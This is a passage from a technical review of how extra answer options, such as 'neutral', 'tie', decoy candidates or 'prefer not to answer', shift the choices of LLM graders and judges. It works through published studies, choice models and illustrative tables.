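Datasets with longer scales may simply be harder, so Gao and colleagues also varied the number of levels while keeping the texts the same. They took 1,400 items from each of three sources with continuous scores, two for toxicity and one for the similarity of sentence pairs. They divided the scores into 2 levels, then 3, and so on up to 14, once with equally spaced cuts and once with about the same number of texts in each level.

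The table gives results for the balanced version, averaged over the three sources. The gap is the percentage difference between the effective number of levels the model used and the effective number in the correct grades.

| Model | Gap, 2 levels | Gap, 14 levels | Accuracy, 2 levels | Accuracy, 14 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 4.1 | 45.6 | 70.9% | 13.6% |
| Kev-0.8B | 22.7 | 73.5 | 55.1% | 8.7% |
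| Kev-4B | 2.1 | 31.6 | 70.4% | 12.4% |
| Kev-9B | 3.9 | 25.1 | 69.3% | 12.2% |
| StartLux-27B | 4.0 | 46.5 | 78.8% | 16.5% |

Given 14 levels, Jev effectively used between seven and eight. The gap grew in all nine models, but its size depended on where the cuts were. With equally spaced cuts, Kev-9B's gap rose only from 4.4 to 8.6.

Some of the drop in accuracy is expected, because guessing would be right half the time with two levels and 7 percent of the time with 14. Accuracy also counts a near miss as an error on both scales. On a measure that penalises large misses more than small ones, and with equally spaced cuts, Jev's agreement with the correct order rose from 0.437 to 0.504 on the longer scale. The longer scale therefore carried some extra information, though Jev left much of it unused.

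The number of options alone doesn't explain the gap. On DBpedia, where the labels are unordered types of things, Jev stayed at least 98.9 percent accurate with 2 to 14 labels, and its gap stayed below 0.4. But this task was so easy that it is a poor comparison for grading toxicity.

Reversals in data like these are also hard to count because the graders are very sensitive to the order of the labels. On six of the ordered datasets, Gao and colleagues shuffled the labels in two ways. Jev gave the same grade under both orders for only 74 percent of the items, compared with 98 percent on three unordered tasks. The open models gave matching grades for 58 to 78 percent of the items. Overall accuracy barely changed because gains and losses cancelled out.

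If a comparison of two scales also shuffles the labels, many grades could therefore change even if the extra levels had no effect. Gao and colleagues ran each condition only once, so their results don't separate the effect of order from run-to-run noise.

### When the middle takes more than its share

Two of Gao and colleagues' results concern a middle label more directly. The first comes from ANLI, an entailment dataset with "neutral" as its third label. Its 6,400 items are split almost evenly among the three correct labels. Jev was right on 75 percent, but it chose "neutral" for 38.8 percent of all items and in 51.3 percent of its 1,603 errors.

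These percentages imply that Jev wrongly labeled about 820 entailment or contradiction items "neutral" and confused entailment with contradiction only about 300 times. So when Jev missed an entailment or a contradiction, it chose "neutral" nearly three times out of four. The label's position doesn't explain this, since "neutral" got between 37.2 and 39.6 percent of the choices wherever it appeared on the list.

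Gao and colleagues class ANLI's labels as unordered and treat the result as a clue, not as evidence about scales. They did not run Jev without "neutral". Without that option, the 820 items might have gone to the correct label, the wrong one, or both equally, and only the first outcome would mean that "neutral" had reduced the number of correct answers Jev gave.

The second result comes from a nine-level politeness scale. Each request for a grade offered only three of the levels, including the correct one. The three were neighbours in one condition, such as levels 4, 5 and 6, and far apart in another, such as levels 2, 5 and 8. In both conditions, the lowest, middle and highest of the three were each correct a third of the time. Jev chose the middle one for 22.3 percent of the texts when the levels were neighbours and 68.3 percent when they were far apart. Its accuracy still rose, from 38.2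 to 43.6 percent.

An operator could cause the same effect by accident. If they add "partial" to a pass/fail scale and also rename "pass" and "fail" to "flawless" and "worthless", most of the batch may get the middle grade. This doesn't always happen, since wider gaps between labels reduced Jev's bias on a translation scale and a hate-speech scale. The experiment also replaced the outer labels rather than adding a label to a fixed list.

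### Which scale agrees best with people?

An operator may care more about which scale brings the grader's scores closest to people's than about consistency between scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 150 items from six benchmarks. Each student and model scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100.

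The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. This measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one side always scores a point higher.

The researchers conclude that the 0–5 scale gives the best match overall, but the difference between 0.853 and 0.840 is too small to mean much, and the scales' ranking changed between benchmarks. On sentence similarity, 0–100 did best, with 0.928 against 0.905 for 0–5. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0–10 did best.

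People's own scores also changed with the scale, so the models may not be the cause of the weak result on 0–10. The models' agreement with the six men fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, but their agreement with the six women fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on 0–10, while the women agreed about as well as before.

Li and colleagues let all raters use fractions on all three scales. A rater could give 3.5 out of 5 as easily as 7 out of 10, so the experiment varied the range of the numbers but not how many grades were available. The models' scores still differed across the scales by more than the change of units would explain. A model's agreement with its own scores across scales averaged 0.949 on a toxicity benchmark but only 0.740 on MT-Bench.

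Stronger graders may be less sensitive to how fine the scale is. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested scale granularity as part of an audit of eight judges from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families. They report that it had a smaller effect on the stronger judges but give no figures, so we can't tell whether the remaining effect matters.

### Texts that change category

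In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) compared the scores that the same texts received on different scales. Five language models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and half the scales were centred on zero. Some allowed only whole numbers, while others allowed any number in the range.

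To compare the scales, the researchers converted every score to a number from 0 to 1 and divided that range into three equal categories: low, middle and high. When only the number of points changed, an average of 18.2 percent of texts changed category. The average was 21.5 percent on whole-number scales and 14.9 percent on continuous ones.

The share of texts that changed category varied widely by subject. Counting all three kinds of change (number of points, whole or continuous numbers, and centring on zero), it was 8 to 10 percent for sentiment, 13 to 15 percent for political leaning and 29 to 40 percent for toxicity. A detailed rubric made almost no difference. More reasoning didn't reduce the effect of the number of points either, at least in the three open models the researchers tested.

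The trouble with toxicity came partly from how the models used zero. On continuous scales centred on zero, they placed 47 to 52 percent of comments in the high category, compared with 12 to 22 percent on continuous scales without negative numbers. They seem to have used 0 for "not toxic", although the prompt assigned that meaning to the lowest number and 0 was the middle of the scale.

Jo and colleagues don't report how often a text changed category when a model scored it twice on the same scale. The open models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the changes must be noise. The 18.2 percent is therefore best taken as an upper limit on the effect of the number of points.

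### Mapping five grades back to three

Even without noise, a change of category is not necessarily a reversal. Jo and colleagues' three-point toxicity scale has the labels "not", "moderately" and "extremely" toxic, and their five-point scale adds "slightly" and "strongly" between them. After conversion, "slightly toxic" becomes 0.25, which falls in the low category with "not toxic". A comment that goes from "moderately toxic" to "slightly toxic" therefore changes category, although it has only moved to a new label next to its old one.

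The table shows how 100 comments might move. The numbers are invented.

| Three-point grade | Not, 1 of 5 | Slightly, 2 of 5 | Moderately, 3 of 5 | Strongly, 4 of 5 | Extremely, 5 of 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 40 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Moderately toxic | 1 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 35 |
| Extremely toxic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 41 | 20 | 19 | 11 | 9 | 100 |

Under the rule of equal thirds, 22 comments change category: 19 from "moderately toxic", two from "not toxic" and one from "extremely toxic". But only four of them move from one original label to another. The other 18 move to "slightly" or "strongly", which contraction consistency allows.

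The mapping also affects how toxic the batch appears. Equal thirds put 61 comments in the low category, 19 in the middle and 20 in the high one. If the operator instead counts "slightly" and "strongly" as middle grades, the figures are 41, 50 and 9. The three-point scale gave 50, 35 and 15, which neither rule reproduces. No fixed rule could, because some of the comments now rated "slightly toxic" were rated "not toxic" on the three-point scale and others were rated "moderately toxic".

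To compare old results with new ones, an operator can grade a sample on both scales and use the results to convert between them. Here, 8 of the 20 "slightly toxic" comments had been graded "not toxic" on the old scale and 12 "moderately toxic". Splitting the "slightly toxic" comments in these proportions, and doing the same for "strongly toxic", gives totals of 49, 37 and 14, which are close to the original result. This method works for totals but doesn't show which grade a particular comment would have had. It may also fail on a new batch with a different mix of comments.

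For sentiment, the same rule of thirds is much safer. The three-point scale has "negative", "neutral" and "positive", and the five-point scale adds "very negative" and "very positive" at the ends. "Negative" and "very negative" share the low category, so a text that moves from the low category to the middle one has changed from "negative" to "neutral", which is a reversal. The same percentage of changed categories can therefore mean quite different things for two subjects.

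### Can a finer scale reveal a violation?

Testing IIA means comparing the odds of two labels that appear on both lists. Rajput and colleagues could do this because they kept the old labels unchanged when they added a new one. The survey question in *Measuring the Machine* also allows the test, because the other answers stayed in place when "not at all important" was removed. When Gao and colleagues went from two levels to five, the lowest level changed from "0 to 0.5" to "0 to 0.2", and no label stayed the same. Jo and colleagues' toxicity scales keep the same names, but 3 means "extremely toxic" on one scale and "moderately toxic" on the next.

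A longer scale can still expose an inconsistency if it keeps an old boundary. On a scale from 0 to 1, two equal levels meet at 0.5, and four equal levels have boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If a grader puts a text in the lower of two levels and then in the third of four, it has placed the same text first below 0.5 and then above it. Three or five equal levels don't allow this check, because 0.5 falls inside the middle level.

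Counting such texts would be a start, but a coherent grader can produce a few of them when it reports only its most likely level. Suppose it gives the lower of two levels a probability of 0.52. With four levels, its probabilities might be 0.26, 0.26, 0.40 and 0.08. It would then report the third level, although its probability for a score below 0.5 is still 0.52.

Direct-decision models return the probability of every label, which allows a better test: add the probabilities of the two lower levels and compare the sum with the old probability of the lower half. In this example both are 0.52, so the grader has been consistent even though its reported grade moved from the lower half to the upper half. If the sum had dropped to 0.40, and repeating calls or reshuffling labels didn't produce changes that large, the finer scale would have changed how the grader divides probability between the halves.

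## What happens when a judge comparing two answers gets a third choice?

A pairwise judge compares two answers and reports which is better. Its operator can add a third choice by offering a "tie" label or by including a third answer in the comparison. A tie label describes the original pair, so the judge should choose it more often when the two answers are close. A third answer is another candidate to judge, and its presence normally gives the judge no reason to reverse the order of the other two.

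### Two models of a tie

Suppose answer A has a strength of 2 and answer B has a strength of 1. Without a "tie" label, Luce's formula (which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two options) gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of A.

In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson extended this model by giving "tie" a strength of its own, ν√(v_A·v_B). The constant ν sets how readily the judge calls a tie:

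P(A) = v_A / (v_A + v_B + ν√(v_A·v_B))

P(B) = v_B / (v_A + v_B + ν√(v_A·v_B))

The rest of the probability goes to "tie". Both formulas have the same denominator, so the odds of A against B stay at 2 to 1 for any value of ν, and IIA holds. A label can therefore lie between two others without changing their odds.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper had published a different model in 1967, which applies the threshold idea to comparisons. Their judge perceives the difference between the answers with some random error, and names a winner only if the perceived difference is large enough. A parameter θ of 1 or more sets how large it has to be:

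P(A) = v_A / (v_A + θ·v_B)

P(B) = v_B / (v_B + θ·v_A)

With θ = 1.5, A wins with probability 2 / 3.5 and B with probability 1 / 4. The denominators differ, so they no longer cancel, and the odds rise to 2.29 to 1. B loses a quarter of its wins and A loses a seventh, because a larger share of B's wins were narrow.

| | A wins | Tie | B wins | Ratio of A to B | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
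| No "tie" label | 0.667 | – | 0.333 | 2.00 | – |
| Davidson, ν = 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.179 | 0.274 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Rao and Kupper, θ = 1.5 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.250 | 2.29 | +0.13 |

The value of ν in the table makes the two models' tie rates equal. In both models, adding the tie option raises neither answer's probability and keeps the stronger answer ahead of the weaker one, so regularity and contraction consistency hold. The models differ only in the odds between the two answers.

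### Which data would tell the models apart?

The direct test is to give a judge the same pair of answers with and without "tie" as an option. Davidson's model predicts no shift in the log-odds between the two answers. With θ = 1.5, Rao and Kupper's model predicts no shift for equally strong answers, a shift of 0.13 nats towards the stronger answer at a strength ratio of 2 to 1, and 0.33 nats at 10 to 1. The shift cannot exceed the logarithm of θ, which is 0.41. If the judge returns only verdicts, detecting the 0.13-nat shift on a single pair takes about 4,000 verdicts that name a winner with the tie option and about 4,000 without it.

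Some of the difference between Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's is also visible in data from judges that always had "tie" available. Seeing it requires several pairs, because either model can fit any three probabilities from a single pair exactly. For each pair, an analyst can square the probability of a tie and divide it by the product of the two winning probabilities. In Davidson's model the result is ν² for every pair. In Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 1.5, it falls from 0.25 when the answers are equally strong to 0.08 when one is 10 times as strong as the other. Rao and Kupper's model therefore predicts fewer ties for lopsided pairs, with a tie rate of 7 percent at 10 to 1, compared with 12 percent under Davidson's. This check assumes that the judge is equally ready to call a tie on every pair, which may not be true if the pairs cover different subjects.

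The strengths that researchers report depend on the model they choose. If a judge behaves as Rao and Kupper describe but an analyst fits Davidson's model to our example, the estimated strength ratio will be 2.29 instead of 2.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted Davidson's model to comparisons of where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's reply. To account for position bias, they multiplied the strength of the first version shown by a constant. For advertisements marked as sponsored, the strengths estimated from people's overall preferences were 0.364 for placement at the end and 0.252 for placement late in the reply, a ratio of 1.44. The model assumes that the odds of choosing one placement over the other would be the same if people could not answer "tie". The study could not test this assumption because every comparison offered "tie".

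### How often judges call a tie

Judges rarely call a tie even when it is the correct verdict. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with 400 prompts, each consisting of a question and three formatting rules. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all the rules, then rewrote them to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The researchers told four open-weight judges to compare only how well the answers followed the rules, and to choose "tie" if both followed them equally well. The judges called a tie on 2.4 to 7.3 percent of the pairs. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the two scores were equal for 84.6 to 93.2 percent of the pairs.

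Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a similar gap with GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of replies to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. It scored each reply separately from 0 to 100, and also compared the replies in each pair directly, with "tie" as an option.

| Judge | Equal scores when scored separately | "Tie" when compared directly | Source |
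|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 3.9% | Landesberg |

The low tie rates in direct comparison mean different things in the two studies. The answers in the first study were equally good by design, so nearly all the verdicts that named a winner were wrong. The judges tended to favour the restyled answers even though the prompt told them to consider only the formatting rules.

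In the second, GPT-5 gave equal scores to many replies that it could tell apart when it compared them directly. It used only about 20 different scores, so replies of unequal quality often received the same one. On 3,662 pairs, its separate scores were equal but the reference scores, which are only estimates of quality, favoured one reply. When GPT-5 compared the replies in these pairs directly, it named a winner 97.9 percent of the time and was right on 78.5 percent of the pairs. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3 percent for small differences to 94.1 percent for large ones.

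Neither study's comparison tests the effect of adding "tie", because a judge that scores answers separately never chooses that label. Two equal scores may only mean that the scale is too coarse to separate the answers, or that both got the top score.

Operators can also declare a tie whenever a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. This rule could produce far more ties than the label does. Ai and colleagues had eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge the advertisement placements in both orders. Even the most consistent model gave incompatible verdicts on 24 percent of the comparisons, and the average was 31 percent. (A change from a win to a tie counts as incompatible too.)

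### What happens when instructions encourage ties

A judge's use of "tie" depends heavily on how the prompt defines it. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested five levels of instruction, all of which offered "tie" as a choice. The mildest instruction was to pick the better answer overall. Stricter ones told the judge to ignore citations and source labels, and the strictest required a tie whenever the two final answers were equally correct.

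In one set of pairs, the two answers had the same content, but one also showed its sources. With mild instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the version with sources 85.8 percent of the time and called a tie otherwise. With strict instructions, it correctly called a tie every time.

The stricter instructions did more harm on 100 pairs with a real difference in quality. In each pair, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out part of the supporting evidence. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. The fourth level of instructions still listed completeness as a tiebreaker, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a tie in 28.5 percent of its verdicts and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 21.0 percent. Claude called ties on 42 of the pairs, and the human annotators called ties on only five of those 42.

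GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer 100 percent of the time at the mildest level and 2 percent of the time at the strictest. That drop is less surprising, because the strictest instructions were to call a tie when answers differed only in supporting detail.

At the fourth level, all of Claude's and DeepSeek's verdicts other than ties favoured the complete answer. Both judges thus moved some correct verdicts to "tie" but none to the weaker answer, which is the kind of change that contraction consistency allows.

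A small change in wording can determine almost every verdict. Zhao and colleagues had Claude judge 50 pairs of answers to financial questions, where one answer in each pair omitted a step of the calculation. Claude never called a tie when given a paraphrase of the fourth-level instructions, but always called one when the instructions required a tie if the final answers matched. An operator who adds a "tie" option should therefore say whether it means that the conclusions agree or that the answers are equally good in every respect.

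### Does the winner change?

None of these four studies gave a judge the same pairs with and without "tie", so they don't show how the label affects which answer wins. The low tie rates don't guarantee that the effect is small, since even labels with almost no probability shifted Jev's odds.

Even if no verdict reverses, adding "tie" can change which of two systems wins a comparison overall. Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 prompts. Without "tie", X wins 55 times and Y wins 45 times. When the operator adds the label, 25 of X's wins and five of Y's become ties:

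| | X wins | Tie | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "tie" | 55 | – | 45 |
| With "tie" | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Y now leads, and it still leads by 55 to 45 if each tie counts as half a win for both. This can happen with a judge that is consistent on every pair, when X is often slightly better and Y is better less often but by a wider margin. The two totals measure different things, since the first counts every win and the second ignores the narrow ones.

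A higher rate of agreement with people can be misleading for a similar reason. Suppose a judge that has to name a winner agrees with people on 70 of 100 pairs. The operator then adds "tie", and the judge uses it for 40 difficult pairs, on 20 of which it had agreed with people. It now agrees with people on 50 of the remaining 60 pairs, or 83 percent. Its verdicts on those 60 pairs are the same as before, and the rate rose only because the judge stopped picking winners on pairs where it did no better than chance.

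An evaluator can test whether offering a third choice changes which answer the judge prefers by having it compare the same pairs with and without that choice. Among the pairs where the judge picks a winner both times, the evaluator counts how many winners change and compares that count with how many change when the judge is rerun with the same choices.

### Adding a third answer

In an appendix to their study, Tripathi and colleagues tested the effect of a third answer. They used the UltraFeedback dataset, which has several answers to each prompt, and two Llama 3 models as judges. A judge compared answers A, B and C, then A, B and D. They counted how often the preference between A and B reversed when D replaced C. They kept A and B in the same order in the prompt and placed the third answer either before or after them.

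| Position of the third answer | Llama 3 8B, overall | Llama 3 8B, instruction following | Llama 3 70B, overall | Llama 3 70B, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| First | 17.0% | 14.6% | 13.5% | 11.0% |

(The caption of the original table calls these figures intransitivity, but its column headings match the replacement test.)

A genuine reversal of a judge's preference between A and B when D replaces C breaks even the weaker version of IIA, which requires only that the order of two options not depend on the third. It doesn't necessarily break contraction consistency, because that rule concerns only the winner. If C wins when the judge compares A, B and C, the order of A and B in that comparison doesn't affect whether the judge satisfies the rule.

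However, some of these reversals may be noise. If a judge's answers vary at random and it prefers A to B with probability p each time, two independent comparisons will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.94, this is about 11 percent, slightly more than the 10.5 percent for the smaller model. The researchers don't report how often the preference reversed when they repeated the same comparison, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from replacing C with D.

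Moving the third answer from last to first raised the overall reversal rate by more than six percentage points in both models. A judge may read the other answers differently after reading C or D, but a change of position could also make close comparisons noisier.

The test switches the third answer between C and D but doesn't include a comparison of A and B alone. It can show that a preference depends on the third answer, but not whether C or D caused the change. An evaluator could find out by also running each pair without a third answer.

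### Decoy candidates in hiring

The attraction effect makes a more specific prediction than the replacement test does, namely that a third option should help the option that is clearly better than it. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) tested this by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six jobs. Each job required two qualifications, which the prompt described as equally important.

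The nursing job shows how the test worked:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The decoy has less experience than the target in both areas, but more than the competitor in patient care. A careful recruiter has no reason to hire the decoy, and its presence should not help the target.

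The researchers varied the order of the candidates. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and estimated GPT-4's from 600 answers per condition. Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target for all six jobs. It made GPT-4 more likely to do so for five, with no significant effect for the mechanical engineer. These increases violate regularity, which the "tie" models above always satisfy. When the decoy had the same degree as the target, the effect also appeared for the mechanical engineer.

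Valkanova and Yordanov then gave the decoy every possible combination of qualifications. A decoy clearly worse than the competitor helped the competitor instead, while one clearly worse than both candidates had little effect. The longer list probably didn't simply confuse the models, because the direction of the effect depended on which candidate the decoy resembled.

The same experiment produced strong signs of a compromise effect in GPT-4 and weaker ones in GPT-3.5. For example, when the new candidate had one year of one qualification and eight of the other, the target had the most balanced profile, and its probability of being chosen rose. When the new candidate was the most balanced, the target's probability fell sharply. The second case is closer to adding "partial" to a pass/fail scale, but the fall alone doesn't show that the odds between the original candidates changed.

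The researchers point out that candidates could exploit the attraction effect by submitting a second, weaker CV. Old versions of a CV might have the same effect by accident. A judge that picks the best of several AI answers could face a similar problem if one answer is a slightly worse version of another.

Warning the models about the effect did not reliably reduce their bias. The researchers explained the effect in the prompt, gave an example and recommended ways to avoid it, but the average bias did not change significantly in either model. In GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for some jobs and slightly increased it for others. With only six jobs, the test could have missed a moderate average improvement.

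He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3 for the decoy effect, using scenarios that included hiring, holidays and smartphones. They list six of the eight biases they studied as prevalent, including the decoy effect, and describe the other two, sunk cost and group attribution, as having minimal impact.

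Some of the decoys may not have been clearly inferior, however. In the smartphone scenario, the decoy has the same camera and memory as one of the original phones and a weaker battery, but its listed prices include $600, while the original phones cost $800 or $900. Choosing a cheaper phone with a weaker battery can be reasonable, and the cheaper option may also change what counts as a fair price for the others.

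All the models in these two hiring studies date from 2024 or earlier. Valkanova and Yordanov also required single-letter answers, so their results don't show whether a model that compares the candidates in writing first would still favour the target.

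## Do a model's answers about itself change when it may answer "neither" or "unsure"?

"Neither" and "unsure" are harder to interpret when a model answers questions about itself than when it judges two answers to be tied. Someone else can read the two answers and check the judgment, but can't check in the same way whether a model really has no preference between honesty and privacy.

It helps to measure how often a model answers "neither" separately from whether the balance between its other answers changes, because the first doesn't determine the second. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 70 percent of the time and disagrees 30 percent of the time, then answers "neither" half the time once that option is added. It might now agree 35 percent of the time and disagree 15 percent, which keeps the balance, or agree 40 percent and disagree 10 percent, which shifts the log-odds of agreeing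 over disagreeing by 0.54 nats.

### What people do with a middle answer

Survey researchers have studied the same problem in people. In 1980, Stanley Presser and Howard Schuman published a series of split-ballot experiments, in which interviewers asked two random halves of a sample slightly different versions of a question. In one experiment, interviewers asked everyone whether divorce should be easier or harder to obtain, but offered only one half a third choice, "stay as it is now."

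Offering the middle position typically raised its share by 10 to 20 percentage points. The ratio between the two sides usually stayed about the same, and people with weak feelings on the issue were the most likely to move to the middle. In later experiments, published in 1987, George Bishop also found that many more people choose a middle answer when it is offered. But he concluded that these people would not necessarily split like everyone else if they had to choose a side. If they would split differently, adding the middle answer changes the ratio.

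A stable ratio in a survey is weaker evidence for IIA than it looks, because each person answered only one form of the question. The experiments therefore compare groups, and opposite shifts in different people could cancel out. A model can answer both forms of the same question many times, which allows a much stricter test.

### Models that rank their own values

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 language models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To find a model's stated preferences, they asked which of two values it put first. To find its revealed preferences, they gave it moral dilemmas in which each action served different values, and inferred a ranking from its choices in 3,000 of them. Each task had two versions, one in which the model had to pick a side and one in which it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

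The models answered "equal preference" or "depends" far more often than people typically choose a middle position. Depending on the model, these neutral answers made up 48.2 to 100 percent of stated preferences. Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "depends", while Gemma 3 4B chose "equal preference" about 70 percent of the time. "Equal preference" is a midpoint, whereas choosing "depends" rejects the question as too general. The researchers added both options at once, so the results don't show the effect of either alone.

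The researchers then compared each model's stated ranking with its revealed one, leaving out all neutral answers. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
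| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The allowed answers also affected the measured relationship between capability and self-consistency. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, more capable models were more self-consistent when only the stated-preference measure allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.58). When both measures forced a choice, there was no significant relationship.

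Mahajan and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the removal of forced choices. A model that has to choose between two values it holds about equally will pick one almost arbitrarily, which adds noise to its ranking. Allowing it to answer "equal preference" removes these picks. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the model's other answers stay the same, which the correlation alone can't show.

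A ranking can also change without the model reversing any of its choices. Suppose a value wins 12 of its 15 forced comparisons, a win rate of 80 percent. If nine of the wins and one of the losses become neutral, three wins and two losses remain. The win rate falls to 60 percent, and the value may drop several places in the ranking.

To separate the two explanations, one could return to the forced choices and keep only the pairs on which the model later stated a preference. If those forced choices agree with the revealed ranking as well as the later answers do, the filter explains the whole gain. If they don't, some answers must have changed. Mahajan and colleagues have published the models' answers, so this check should be fairly easy.

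Heavy use of neutral answers makes the balance hard to measure, and a model that always answers "depends" has no measurable balance. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, with 15 comparisons for each value. If 90 percent of the answers are neutral, each value has on average only 1.5 comparisons left. This is probably why agreement collapsed when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, and the collapse doesn't mean that the models' values reversed. Repeating the questions helps, but detecting a shift of 0.2 nats at 70 to 30 takes 1,900 usable answers per list, which at that rate would require about 19,000 answers on the longer list.

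### A neutral option in choices between social groups

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* is the study of social bias that found little effect from the option "Skip" in yes/no questions. It also asked ten open-weight models to choose directly between two groups, such as men and women, with and without a final option, "Prefer not to answer". These questions aren't about the model itself, but the answers reveal attitudes that it might not state openly.

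The researchers measured balance with the parity gap, the difference between the two groups' shares. A gap of 60 points means a split of 80 to 20. They conclude that the neutral option rarely moves the gap by more than 5 points, but their figures for gender do not support this, since the gap moved by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Benchmark and what the model chooses | Share of "Prefer not to answer", by model | Models whose gap moved by 5 points or more | Largest move |
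|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: between a stereotype and its opposite | 0.4–19.6% | 1 of 10 | 58.0 to 63.8 |
| RedditBias: the same, with other sentences | 0.5–43.6% | 4 of 10 | 69.2 to 81.8 |
| DecodingTrust: who is more likely to have made a toxic statement | 0–84.0% | 3 of 10 | 44.8 to 63.2 |
| DiscrimEvalGen: who should get an advantage | 38.4–98.0% | 6 of 10 | 77.4 to 32.6 |
| BBQ: who fits a description, without evidence | 80.5–99.7% | 9 of 10 | 34.2 to 5.4 |

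The balance held best on StereoSet, where the models seldom declined to answer, and worst on BBQ, where they nearly always did. The largest move was in Llama 3.1 70B, which declined to say who should get an advantage 91.9 percent of the time. If its preference kept the same direction, the split went from about 89 to 11 to about 66 to 34. (The published gaps have no sign, so a change of direction would be invisible.)

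Because these are totals, a selection effect could explain the shifts even if the model's odds stayed the same on every question. But the figures also don't show that a neutral option leaves the balance unchanged. Neutral options don't always make models look fairer, either. The gap usually shrank on BBQ, but on RedditBias and DecodingTrust every shift of 5 points or more widened it.

How often models took the neutral option depended heavily on the form of the question. When the question about an advantage mentioned only one group and allowed "yes", "no" or "Skip", models skipped it 0.1 to 15.9 percent of the time. When there were two groups to compare, the same models declined 38.4 to 98.0 percent of the time.

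A model's claim to have no preference may also be wrong. The researchers took answers that described a forced choice as random and checked whether the model picked the same group again after they swapped the order of the options. Random choices would match half the time, but Llama 3.1 70B's matched 89.8 percent of the time on the question about an advantage. The researchers found these answers by searching for keywords, which they admit is a fragile method, but most models still showed a clear preference when told outright to answer at random. An answer of "no preference" therefore needs testing too, since it doesn't prove that the model would be even-handed if it had to choose.

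### Compromises in moral dilemmas

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, gave 307 moral dilemmas to people and to 15 language models, first with two options and then with four. One added option was a compromise that served both sides, and the other recast the problem, for example by bringing in a person whom the original options ignored. The two-option round provides the baseline needed to test for menu effects.

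People chose one of the two new options in about 61 percent of the dilemmas. The models chose one 41.0 percent of the time when people had written the options and 82.0 percent of the time when GPT-5 had. People's rate differed by only two points between the two sets. The sets contained different dilemmas, so authorship may not fully explain the models' gap, but the gap is a reason not to treat the popularity of a middle answer as a fixed trait of a model.

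The instructions mattered too. The main prompt told models to consider whether an option was ethical, whether it was feasible and whether it helped to resolve the conflict. The last criterion tends to favor a compromise. With a neutral prompt, all 12 models in a follow-up test chose the new options less often. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 66.1 to 53.4 percent.

The results are less useful for judging the balance between the original options. Choi and colleagues report which values the chosen options served, such as freedom or wisdom, and how the mix changed. In the dilemmas about human conflicts, the share of freedom fell by 7.1 percentage points in GPT-5's choices but by 0.8 points in people's. This could mean that the option serving freedom lost more than its rival, or that both lost equally to a compromise that served wisdom instead. Telling these apart would require comparing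 the votes for the two original options in each dilemma. Even then, the effect of the compromise would remain uncertain because two options were added at once.

Any comparison with people would also have to be at the group level, because different participants answered the two-option and four-option versions, with five people per dilemma.

### Twelve models and a portfolio nobody should want

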